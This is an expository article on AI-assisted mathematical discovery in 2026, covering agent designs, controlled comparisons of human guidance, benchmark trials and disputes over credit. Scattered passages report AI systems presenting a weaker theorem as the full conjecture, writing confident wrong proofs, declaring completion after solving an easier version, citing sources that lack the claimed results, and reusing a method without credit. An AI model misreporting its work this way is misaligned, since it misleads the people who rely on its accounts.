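The equation y² = x³ − 2 describes an *elliptic curve*. The point (3, 5) on this curve is a rational point, meaning that both coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The tangent there meets the curve again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more lines produces infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate its rational points in this way, apart from finitely many exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit.

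In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by starting from a *K3 surface*, a shape that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves. Formulas give 17 independent points on a typical slice, and he searched for slices with more. Ranks are hard to calculate, so searches of this kind usually begin with a score that is easier to compute, the number of solutions a curve has modulo many primes. Curves of high rank tend to have more of these solutions, so the search continues by looking for additional points on the curves with the best scores. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found 12 extra points on one slice of the same surface, which raised the record to 29.

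Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31, which appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 and 23 August 2026. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple but both knew the field well. By October, Elkies and Klagsbrun, now working with Samuel Li, had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

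In August Elkies published formulas for his K3 surface in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026). He did most of the work in 2006 and used no AI, but news of the AI-assisted records prompted him to write it up.

Andrej Dujella's web page *Rank ≥ 32* gives the equation of the latest record curve and 32 points on it. A computer can prove that the rank is at least 32 by checking that the points satisfy the equation and using a determinant to show that they are independent. According to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026), the claim that the rank is exactly 32 also assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the latter is still open. Knowing this curve's exact rank would not tell us whether another curve has rank 33.

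## The same problem with and without guidance

AlphaEvolve found much larger gaps in its Nikodym sets once somebody told it that larger gaps were possible. The effect was easy to see because the team ran the same system on the same problem twice and changed only the hint. Mathematicians have since made similar comparisons for whole research proofs, though rarely under such controlled conditions. Most involve Rethlas, Danus and Pharos, three open-source agents from a group centred on Peking University. Liu, who helped to develop the agents, describes several comparisons.

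### From one author to a research group

Rethlas alternates between a generator, which writes a proof, and a verifier, which checks it. The proof is written as a *blueprint*, a document of lemmas and proofs that ends with the theorem in its original wording. The generator keeps its notes from round to round, including a record of failed attempts, while the verifier starts fresh each time. The generator can search about 8.5 million statements from papers and textbooks, but only in every second round.

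*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended this design from one generator to between three and nine, called workers, which run at once and share a *fact graph*. Each fact is a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and arrows show which earlier facts the proof uses. A worker can cite a fact without rereading its proof, so no worker has to keep track of the whole argument. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system deletes it along with everything that depends on it. For example, if B uses A, and D uses B and C, then deleting A also removes B and D but leaves C.

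Plans, counterexamples and dead ends go into a separate shared memory, which workers can read but cannot cite as proof. A main agent assigns tasks and follows the results, but has no tool for adding facts. The run ends when the target theorem or its refutation becomes a fact.

Pharos keeps the fact graph but suits stronger models. A Danus worker spent around ten minutes on each fact, while a Pharos worker spends one to two hours on a harder one. The main agent also maintains a *route board*, which lists every approach, its state and what to try next.

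### An algebraic proof of Hartshorne's conjecture

In 1979 Shigefumi Mori proved Hartshorne's conjecture that projective space is the only smooth variety (a shape defined by polynomial equations) whose tangent directions have a certain positivity property. Mori's method involves finding *rational curves*, which are curves, such as circles, whose points are given by ratios of polynomials in a single parameter. Part of the proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, and the method then carries the result back to ordinary numbers. In 1986 Yoichi Miyaoka and Mori used this method to show that if a curve on a smooth variety satisfies a certain positivity condition, a rational curve passes through each point of the original curve.

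Bin Guo and Song-Yan Xie wanted a proof of this theorem that avoids the detour through primes. Such a proof would also give a new proof of Hartshorne's conjecture. They and a colleague first tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface, then used Pharos, which ran on GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | many rounds of expert guidance | no proof |
| Pharos | none beyond the problem | proof after 19 h 57 min |
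| Pharos | experts' notes at the start | essentially the same proof after 11 h 38 min |

The unaided run happened by accident. Guo and Xie (2026) write in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* that they had archived their earlier failed attempts with AI systems so that Pharos would not repeat them, but somebody forgot to include the archives. After about 19 hours, the two experts received a progress report full of approaches the archives should have ruled out, and they suggested stopping the run. The Pharos team kept it going because one direction still looked promising, and the proof arrived an hour later.

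The proof uses *jets*, which are polynomial paths

s + B₁t + B₂t² + … + Bₖtᵏ

that satisfy the variety's equations only approximately, with errors beginning after the term in tᵏ. Let δ be the highest degree among the equations. The positivity condition makes it possible to choose k and the paths so that every coefficient from about order k/δ onwards vanishes. Substituting such a path into one of the equations gives a polynomial of degree less than k. But the path satisfies the equation up to order k, so all the coefficients of this polynomial are zero. The path therefore satisfies the equation exactly, and it traces out a rational curve on the variety.

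In the guided run, Pharos received four groups of suggestions, which described failed routes and some directions that looked promising. The final proof used none of these directions, but within an hour Pharos had found counterexamples showing where each one failed, and these failures pointed to the missing step. It reached the key statement about jets after 10 h 46 min, compared with 15 h 43 min in the unguided run. Overall, the suggestions reduced the time by about 42% and, judging by the share of the subscription allowance used, the computing by roughly two thirds.

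Guidance may still have helped GPT-6 Astra Pro, which probably failed because good advice could not make up for a much shorter search. Pharos's unaided run consisted of 751 separate model sessions, which wrote 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person could read and answer in a chat.

### The Manin constant

Modular functions, which are highly symmetric, parametrise every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. The *Manin constant* c is a whole number that compares the natural scales on the curve and on the modular side. In 1971 Yuri Manin conjectured that c is always 1 or −1 for a suitably chosen curve and parametrisation. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On the Manin Constant*, prove the conjecture with the help of AI and list their prompts, which gave the models different amounts of guidance.

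| System | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | a request to solve the problem | a weaker theorem, presented as the full conjecture |
| ChatGPT-6 Pro | many prompts, including a mathematical hint | proof |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | news that a 22-page proof existed | a cleaner proof |
| Rethlas with GPT-6 Astra | the statement only | essentially the same cleaner proof |

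Zhuoni Chi gave the model the mathematical hint after it got stuck on one approach, telling it to consider global properties "such as torsions and rational points" and to aim for a proof that c is 1 or 2. *Torsion* points are points that give zero when added to themselves some number of times. The proof shows that all points that give zero when added to themselves c times have rational coordinates. By a standard theorem, the rational numbers must then include every c-th root of 1. The only rational roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so c is 1 or 2, and a separate argument rules out 2. Chi named the right objects and intermediate goal, but not the method that connects them.

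Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, obtained the cleaner proof without giving any mathematical advice. Nie started a new session from the files with the weaker theorem, and told the model that the approach in them was wrong and that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed. As with the hint about Nikodym sets, the model was given the information that success was possible, but here Nie also told it which approach to drop.

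Liu contrasts GPT-6 Astra, which needed many rounds of guidance when used by itself, with Rethlas, which produced its proof fully automatically. The difference was smaller in Nie's run, where GPT-6 Astra in a general-purpose coding agent needed only one message, which contained no new mathematics.

Even the run with only the statement may have had help from outside the prompt. The central step applies a recent theorem about modular functions in a way that closely resembles a 2026 paper by Hongbo Yin. The logs contain no sign that the agents read this paper before finding their proofs, but Chi and colleagues cannot rule out that the models saw it in training. They also report that Yiyang Wang first asked GPT-6 Astra questions about Yin's paper and then told it to prove that c divides 2, which it quickly did. Yin's method was evidently a very strong hint, and a prompt cannot show whether a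 model has already learned it.

People also had to decide when to trust the proof. Twelve AI checks of a draft found no mistakes. The refereeing agent OSVerify, which was also the verifier in the Rethlas run, then found a false claim that affected three places, and suggested a fix.

### Cocharacters and tangent classes

If two matrices with rational entries are similar over the complex numbers, they are also similar over the rationals. Brian Conrad suggested an analogous question about *cocharacters*, which are maps from the multiplicative group of a field into a group defined by polynomial equations. If two cocharacters are conjugate over a larger field, are they already conjugate over the smaller one? Mathematicians knew the answer in important special cases but not in general. GPT-5.5 Pro and Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, both settled the easy cases. For the general case, GPT-5.5 Pro gave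 a wrong proof, while Rethlas proved in 44 minutes that the answer is yes.

That proof had one faulty reference, which resulted from a human instruction. Rethlas requires the generator to quote the full statement of every theorem it cites. One theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it cited a free survey instead. The survey's version of the theorem lacks the part the proof uses.

The comparison on *tangent classes* used results that Ronnie Cheng had told Liu about. Some matroids come from a linear space, and each of these has an associated smooth variety with a tangent bundle, which records the directions at every point. The problem was to construct a matching algebraic object for all matroids, including those with no such variety, and to prove three properties of it. Cheng delayed posting the finished paper so that the models could not find the solution there. Cheng and Liu gave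 the same prompt to three systems (*Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, 2026). Only Danus produced a solution. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and Rethlas failed in all three runs, partly because it confused closely related notions.

Danus proved 3,157 facts, some of which depended on chains of up to 54 earlier facts. Liu reports that the main theorem needs only 499 of them, while Liu and colleagues count 664. By either count, about four fifths of the facts went unused. The shared memory also recorded 636 proof attempts, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends.

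Danus reported that it had finished, but Cheng and Liu noticed that it had solved an easier version of the problem, which allowed fractions where they had wanted whole numbers. This happened partly because their prompt used the same symbol for both versions. Danus then solved the version they had meant. Cheng and Liu also found a lemma that the verifier had accepted without a valid proof. The lemma is true and has a short proof in Cheng's paper.

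Liu and colleagues attribute Danus's success to the organisation around the models, because its workers and verifier ran on the same models as in Rethlas. But Danus also used Claude Opus 4.8 as its main agent and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. Its seven workers had about 50 active hours, whereas a typical Rethlas run lasts one to five hours. The fact graph may well have been essential for using this time productively, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the extra computing.

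Liu and colleagues also list what people contributed to five other problems. Danus needed no mathematical help with the *Matryoshka numbers*, a sequence that begins 1, 2, 10, 72. In about 90 minutes it proved a conjecture that the numbers grow like a constant times n! · n⁴.

In a problem about foliations, which divide a variety into lower-dimensional layers, Danus split the task into five cases and solved three of them by a method the experts had not expected. It then got stuck on the two cases the experts considered easier. An expert who had helped create a recent tool suggested using it, and Danus finished the proof. In another problem, the obstacle was much simpler. Danus had misread "dimension ≥ 3" in a PDF as "dimension > 3", and an expert pointed out the mistake.

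Comparing each run before and after these interventions suggests that a single idea or correction from an expert can be decisive, though Danus might have recovered by itself with more time. Liu and colleagues doubt that more time always helps, because they observe that when no single call to a model proposes the necessary idea, extra workers only add shallow results.

### Expert habits in written form

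An expert who supervises a long project decides which approaches to continue, remembers what has failed and suggests simple cases to try. Pharos did all of this in its unaided run on the Miyaoka–Mori theorem. It began with seven routes, mostly based on known techniques, eventually divided them into 30 branches, and recorded 82 dead ends and 75 specific obstacles. After about 14 hours it tried a new idea on special models, and in a later branch it extended the idea to the general argument with jets. The final proof used only four of the 273 facts, and one of those four came from a different route.

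People had written such habits into the agents' instructions. Rethlas, for instance, is instructed to construct toy examples of low degree or small dimension, make sure they satisfy all the assumptions, and check whether the conclusion holds. Such advice takes much less human effort than personal supervision, because people write it once and the agent can use it on any problem. It is also much less specific than Chi's hint about torsion points.

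Better models may need less of this advice. Pharos leaves out the outside consultant and several other parts of Danus that had compensated for weaker models, and Liu reports that Danus can even limit stronger models. The comparisons above mostly switch the whole system on or off. Measuring how much the written habits contribute would require removing only those habits while keeping the verifier, the memory and the amount of computing the same.

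### AutoMath and a Ramsey number

Some agents also choose their own problems. *An Automated Proof That R(B_8, B_10) = 37* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) presents a result from Jeremy Kalfus's program AutoMath, which uses existing language models to look for open problems and attempt them. AutoMath ran for about 30 minutes, mainly with GPT-5.4, and found both the problem and the proof.

A *book* Bₜ consists of t triangles that all share one edge. R(B₈, B₁₀) is the smallest n such that every graph with n vertices contains B₈ or has a complement that contains B₁₀. (The complement joins exactly the pairs of vertices that the graph does not.) Mathematicians already knew that the answer was 37 or 38, so AutoMath had to show that no graph with 37 vertices avoids both books. Suppose such a graph exists.

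1. Each edge lies in at most 7 triangles, and each non-edge lies in at most 9 triangles of the complement. If there are e edges, there are 666 − e non-edges. Every triangle has three sides, so the two graphs together have at most 7e/3 + 3(666 − e) triangles.
2. We can also count these triangles from the degrees. There are 7,770 sets of three vertices. If a set is not a triangle in either graph, an edge meets a non-edge at exactly two of its vertices. A vertex of degree d has d(36 − d) such meetings, so the number of triangles is 7,770 minus half the sum of d(36 − d) over all vertices.
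3. Together, these two counts imply that the sum of 106d − 3d² over all vertices is at least 34,632. For whole numbers d, this expression is at most 936, which it reaches only at d = 18. Since 37 × 936 = 34,632, there is no room to spare. Every vertex must have degree 18, every edge must lie in exactly 7 triangles, and any two unconnected vertices must have exactly 10 common neighbours.
4. Now write the graph as a matrix with a 1 for each connected pair of vertices and 0 elsewhere. The conditions in step 3 force its eigenvalues to be 18, once, and (−3 + √41)/2 and (−3 − √41)/2, 18 times each. Their sum is 18 − 54 = −36. But the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are all 0 here. This is a contradiction.

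The problem statement mentions neither the matrix nor its eigenvalues, so AutoMath introduced an auxiliary object, though a standard one in this field. Nobody chose the problem for it or steered the attempt, but people had designed the program and, in earlier work, narrowed the answer to two numbers. Kalfus and Lidický checked the proof and rewrote it for clarity. AutoMath tried and failed to formalise the proof in Lean. GPT-5.5 Pro later did so with substantial help from Konstantin Slutsky. Before that, AI systems had often formalised only the last step and assumed the results of the first three.

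This success shows that one short proof needed no guidance. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems AutoMath tried and failed to solve.

### How to measure the value of guidance

Many of the conditions compared here had only one run. Long searches depend heavily on chance, and Pharos verified the main idea in its unaided proof only 11 minutes before the end. Another unaided run might have finished in 12 hours or not at all, so the eight hours that the hints appeared to save could be partly luck. Even three runs give little information, because a system that solves a problem in half of its runs will fail all three one time in eight.

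The developers also helped choose the problems, sometimes because a standard model had already failed on them. This favours the new system. Suppose two systems each solve a random half of all problems. If we test only on problems the first system failed, the second will still solve half of them and look far better, even though the two are equally good. Cheng and Liu reduced this bias by giving all three systems the same prompt, but they knew beforehand that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to prove Cheng's results.

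A better trial would start with about 100 recent theorems whose proofs are still unpublished, chosen by people who did not build the agents. All the problems would then be solvable, and the models could not have read the solutions. Before any run, the mathematician who proved each theorem would write down three kinds of help:

- an assurance that a proof of a certain length exists
- a list of approaches that fail, with reasons
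- the key idea in one or two sentences

The agent would attempt every problem three times with each kind of help and three times with the statement alone. The model, instructions, tools and computing budget would stay the same, and the people judging the proofs would not know what help the agent had received. Failed runs would count too. Repeating the trial with a plain model on the same budget would show whether a better harness reduces the need for hints.

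Live steering needs a separate test because it can do harm. Experts could read progress reports at fixed times and write down whether they would stop or redirect the run. The researchers would give the agent this advice in a random half of the runs and withhold it in the other half. The runs without advice would show how often experts would have stopped a run that went on to succeed.

The main part of the trial would take 1,200 runs. Pharos's unaided run used slightly less than two weeks' allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $90. At that rate, the 1,200 runs would cost about $110,000. Checking the proofs would probably be harder to arrange. Liu and colleagues report that experts typically needed a week or two to check what Danus had produced in a day or two. The mathematicians who wrote the unpublished proofs could help, since they would already know where the difficulties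 lie.

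## Runs over whole sets of research problems

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran a small trial with ten theorems whose proofs were still unpublished. They did not compare different kinds of help, but they counted failures as well as successes.

### Ten lemmas with encrypted answers

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research, in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas from larger papers. The team had a proof of each, at most about five pages long, and had never shared these proofs online or in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and revealed them about a week later.

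One question is about graphs. Give each vertex a number, and let the energy of an edge be the squared difference between the numbers at its ends. A set S of vertices is *ε-light* if, for every choice of numbers, the edges inside S have at most a fraction ε of the total energy. Is there a constant c > 0 such that every graph has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its vertices? If every pair of vertices is joined, any set containing at most a fraction ε of the vertices is ε-light. In an irregular graph, how to choose S, the auxiliary object in this problem, is much less clear.

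Before choosing the ten questions, the team tested about 20 on models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that an archived website contained a sketch of the first proof, and that a proof nearly identical to the ninth was already public.

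In the team's own tests, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. The models could not complete the first proof even though the sketch was available online. Two unreleased or specialised systems did better. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six proofs by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in English. OpenAI at first believed that an internal model had solved six, but dropped one after reading the official commentary. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five as probably correct. With only ten questions, the difference between five and six means very little.

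OpenAI's model also had help. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to clarify some proofs after experts had commented. For some questions they picked the best of several attempts, which can matter a lot. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing a correct proof, four attempts will include at least one correct proof 68% of the time, but somebody has to recognise it. The model was still in training, and it solved some questions only after several more days. The score of five out of ten therefore reflects the work of both the model and its developers.

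### A second batch with referees

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used much stricter rules in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran all the systems themselves in May and June on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human intervention. They had already tried the problems on several public models, under an arrangement that kept no data, and none had solved any within 30 minutes.

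Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs, at least two to each proof, without knowing which system had written which. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning the referee would trust an expert to fix any mistake without a further check.

At least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. The best proofs for two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional rectangles. Seven is the combined score of all four systems, so a user of any one of them should expect fewer passes.

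Three of the systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The model by itself, with a single prompt, cost $117 for all ten problems, while the two university harnesses cost $3,186 and $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, but at a substantial price.

The third problem, for example, concerns coins with non-negative weights that add up to 1, each landing heads independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. Two coins of weight 1/2 rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both would have to land heads, and the probability of that, p², is less than p. Three coins of weight 1/3 rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, because at least two would have to land heads, and the probability of that is also less than p. For p = 0.4, for instance,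 it is 0.352.

The mathematicians who set the problem could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to an almost 40-year-old conjecture. The harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University did not find this link. It instead proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which the referees judged to be new. The referees rejected the proofs from the other harness and from GPT-5.5 Pro alone. The successful attempt cost $712, and the attempt with GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost $16. Each system had only one run, so luck may have affected the results.

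Many of the proofs gave great detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. The referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Every First Proof problem had a short proof that somebody already knew, but an open problem may have no short proof, or may be false. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 of them. Liu reports that Aletheia solved four open problems autonomously, or 0.6% of the 700.

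AlphaProof Nexus later had a higher success rate, 2.5%, but it attempted a different set of Erdős problems, so this doesn't show that it is the better system.

A problem can also be listed as open because nobody has noticed that it was already solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier. In January 2026, problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A study of such a list therefore has to separate wrong answers, correct answers that are already in the literature, and correct answers that are new. Finding an old solution is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model could have solved the problem on its own, because the model may only have read or found the relevant paper.

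### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. They include the first proof that some groups are *non-sofic*, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate them in a certain sense, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model Sol. This is the total for all ten, though Willison (2026) gave it as the cost of each. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also formalised each argument in Lean. The $2,000 excludes this later work, the model's training and any failed attempts on other problems.

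In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown did not say how many, and ten successes in 12 attempts would mean something very different from ten in 1,000.

The Lean certificates make the ten results themselves much easier to trust. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking that the formal theorems match the claims has to examine 12 statements, compared with 249 pages of manuscript.

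Levent Alpöge, who had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. He had solutions to five within a day. Five out of ten is not a fair estimate of how often this rival model solves open problems, because OpenAI had already shown that an AI system could solve these ten.

### 372 families from about 4,000 problems

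When OpenAI released a much larger set of results on 6 October, it also published how many problems it had tried. Liu reports about 4,000 problems attempted and 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Press reports seem to disagree because some counted manuscripts, while others counted families and called them "results" or "problems". The results include a solution of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

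Most of this work needed no steering. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the share at "almost all". By contrast, OpenAI's September result on fluid flow took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

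Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is only a rough success rate, for several reasons:

- A family is not the same as a problem. One family might answer several of the 4,000 problems, or several families might come from one.
- OpenAI also counts substantial progress, so some families leave their problem unsolved.
- About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. If half of the families turned out to be wrong, the rate would fall to 4.7%.
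- The rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. A list of obscure questions would give a higher rate than a list of famous ones.

The same figures show about 11 attempts for every family. If a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, each family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking instead of three.

The rates from the different runs need similar care.

| Run | Problems | Solved |
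|---|---|---|
| First Proof, public models | 10 with known proofs | 2 |
| First Proof, OpenAI's internal model | 10 with known proofs | probably 5 |
| First Proof, Aletheia | 10 with known proofs | 6 |
| Second batch, any of four systems | 10 with known proofs | 7 |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 listed as open | 4 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 families, some partial |

Much of the gap between the first four rows and the last two probably comes from differences in the problems. An expert had already solved each First Proof problem with a proof of a few pages. The last two rows are more relevant to replacing experts in the search for new theorems, because nobody had confirmed beforehand that those problems were feasible. But these two rows come from different models and different lists of problems, so they don't measure progress between January and October.

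### Errors found after the release

OpenAI published Lean files for many of the October proofs. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company cautioned readers about the results it had not formalised. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Liu, OpenAI revised 14 others within days.

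These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but nobody could have read all 722 carefully in a few days. The refereeing agent OSVerify examined eleven of them and found a nontrivial mistake in each, which suggests that mistakes are much more common.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed OSVerify around the idea that it is easier to confirm a suspected error than to find one. Its proposer splits a proof in half, splits each half again, and looks for errors in each piece and in the whole proof. Its validator then classifies each suspected error separately as nonexistent, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator classifies any error as substantial.

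OSVerify was tested with a deliberately weak language model on 94 proofs of First Proof problems that experts had already judged. At a setting that rejected no more than 5% of the correct proofs, it rejected 58% of the wrong ones. Asking the same model repeatedly for a verdict on the whole proof and counting the votes caught 36% of the wrong ones.

Suppose 10 out of 100 AI-written proofs are correct. Without a filter, experts would read ten proofs for each correct one. OSVerify would let through about 9.5 of the correct proofs and 38 of the wrong ones, so they would read five, compared with about seven with voting. The real reduction in reading would probably be somewhat smaller, because Nie and colleagues chose the setting using the same proofs they measured the results on.

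They used a much stronger model for the eleven preprints. If half of such papers contained mistakes, the chance that all eleven in a random sample would contain one is 1 in 2,048. The eleven were not a random sample, since they all dealt with central problems, but mistakes are clearly common in this group. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision, so the number of mistakes does not show how many theorems are false.

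### Where the ideas came from

The August results led to a dispute about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own. The proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later corrected this claim.

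In these cases the sources were public, and the complaint was about missing credit. A more serious objection is that the model used other people's unpublished ideas. Liu mentions that researchers in the field raised this possibility about the August results. In October, a Slashdot reader wrote that several mathematicians had traced one of OpenAI's proofs to their private chats, but did not name the mathematicians or the proof. That is hearsay, so the public evidence for this objection is weak.

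OpenAI told Scientific American that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper. This response at least partly answers the complaint about citations but does not address unpublished work or private chats.

Alpöge's experiment provides some indirect evidence. Claude, a competitor's model that presumably had no access to ChatGPT conversations, solved five of the ten problems, four of them with a different argument from Astra's. Private ChatGPT conversations were therefore probably not necessary for solving those five. But the two problems with disputed proofs were not among them, and both companies could have picked up unpublished ideas from drafts or talks posted online. To settle a particular case, a mathematician would need to produce a dated draft or chat containing the key step, and OpenAI would need to search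 its training data for it.

### Recombination and ordinary mathematics

Another objection is that the proofs only recombine known techniques. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of the August proofs, wrote that Astra got further by using tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. Andreas Thom, who co-authored one of the two papers behind the result on non-sofic groups, called that proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

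People reuse techniques too, so any test based on this objection should be one that ordinary mathematics would pass. The second First Proof batch suggests a way to do this. Before the trial, the mathematicians who contributed each problem wrote down what was new in their own solution, and referees could later compare these notes with the machine's solution.

For the second problem, the systems clearly borrowed the main idea from an existing proof. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a smooth Möbius band that does not pass through itself. For First Proof, he posed a version with stretched triangles, to which his theorem does not directly apply. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly, but thought somebody without it might need years. Three systems solved the problem,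 all by adapting his proof. One followed it line by line in places and kept his labels, without citing him.

On the fifth problem, about a randomly driven heat equation, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The human team had needed four to five weeks. The harness was only partly successful on the third problem. It found a new case but missed the link that the problem's human authors considered their main contribution.

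It also helps to know how long the ideas behind a result had been available and whether other people can use the result. The ideas behind the non-sofic proof had been in print since 2019, but nobody had combined them successfully. OpenAI lists five papers that build on its unit-distance disproof from May, which suggests that mathematicians could reuse something from this proof, at least.

The objection is therefore right about many of these proofs. Still, three systems found without a hint that Schwartz's method would work in a new setting, though they did not credit him.

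### Choosing, checking and writing

People have steered these runs less and less. In February, OpenAI's staff suggested strategies and picked the best attempts. By October, one prompt was usually enough, though people still contributed in other ways.

Mathematicians had posed the problems, and someone had to choose which to try. First Proof's organisers estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. They consider inventing questions, definitions and theories at least as important as proving theorems, but left it out because they had no way to test it.

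Checking the proofs took a large share of the human effort. It took 30 specialists to check the 39 proofs in the second batch, most of which were no longer than 12 pages. Lean can reduce this work to reading definitions and statements, but about half of the October manuscripts came without Lean verification.

The referees also criticized the writing. None of the proofs for Schwartz's geometry problem included a figure, and one proof in computability theory spelled out so many obvious steps that readers lost track of the argument. OpenAI credited the October manuscripts to itself, with no human authors, and promised better citations and explanations in future. It also plans to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work through the major results.

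## Case reports: what people contributed to solving famous problems

Most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt. The most famous problems solved in 2026 were solved in more varied ways, and in several cases the people involved have described what they contributed.

The *Jacobian conjecture* has the simplest history. A polynomial map moves points by polynomial formulas. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has the polynomial inverse (x, y) → (x, y − x²). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point, and in this example it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every complex polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem and that Alpöge had Claude Fable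 5 work on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July. The result was a map of degree 7 in three dimensions that has a non-zero constant determinant but no inverse, because it sends different points to the same place. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

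In computer science, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could do much better than n² steps, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The new method needs about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers that saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network.

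Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a deterministic method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which settles a question open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes them as writing that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

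The table sets these cases beside four larger stories, one of which involves two separate proofs. A dash stands where the accounts name nobody.

| Problem | Picked by | Setting chosen by | Decisive object | Steered by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | OpenAI | the model | number fields, from the model | – | nine mathematicians |
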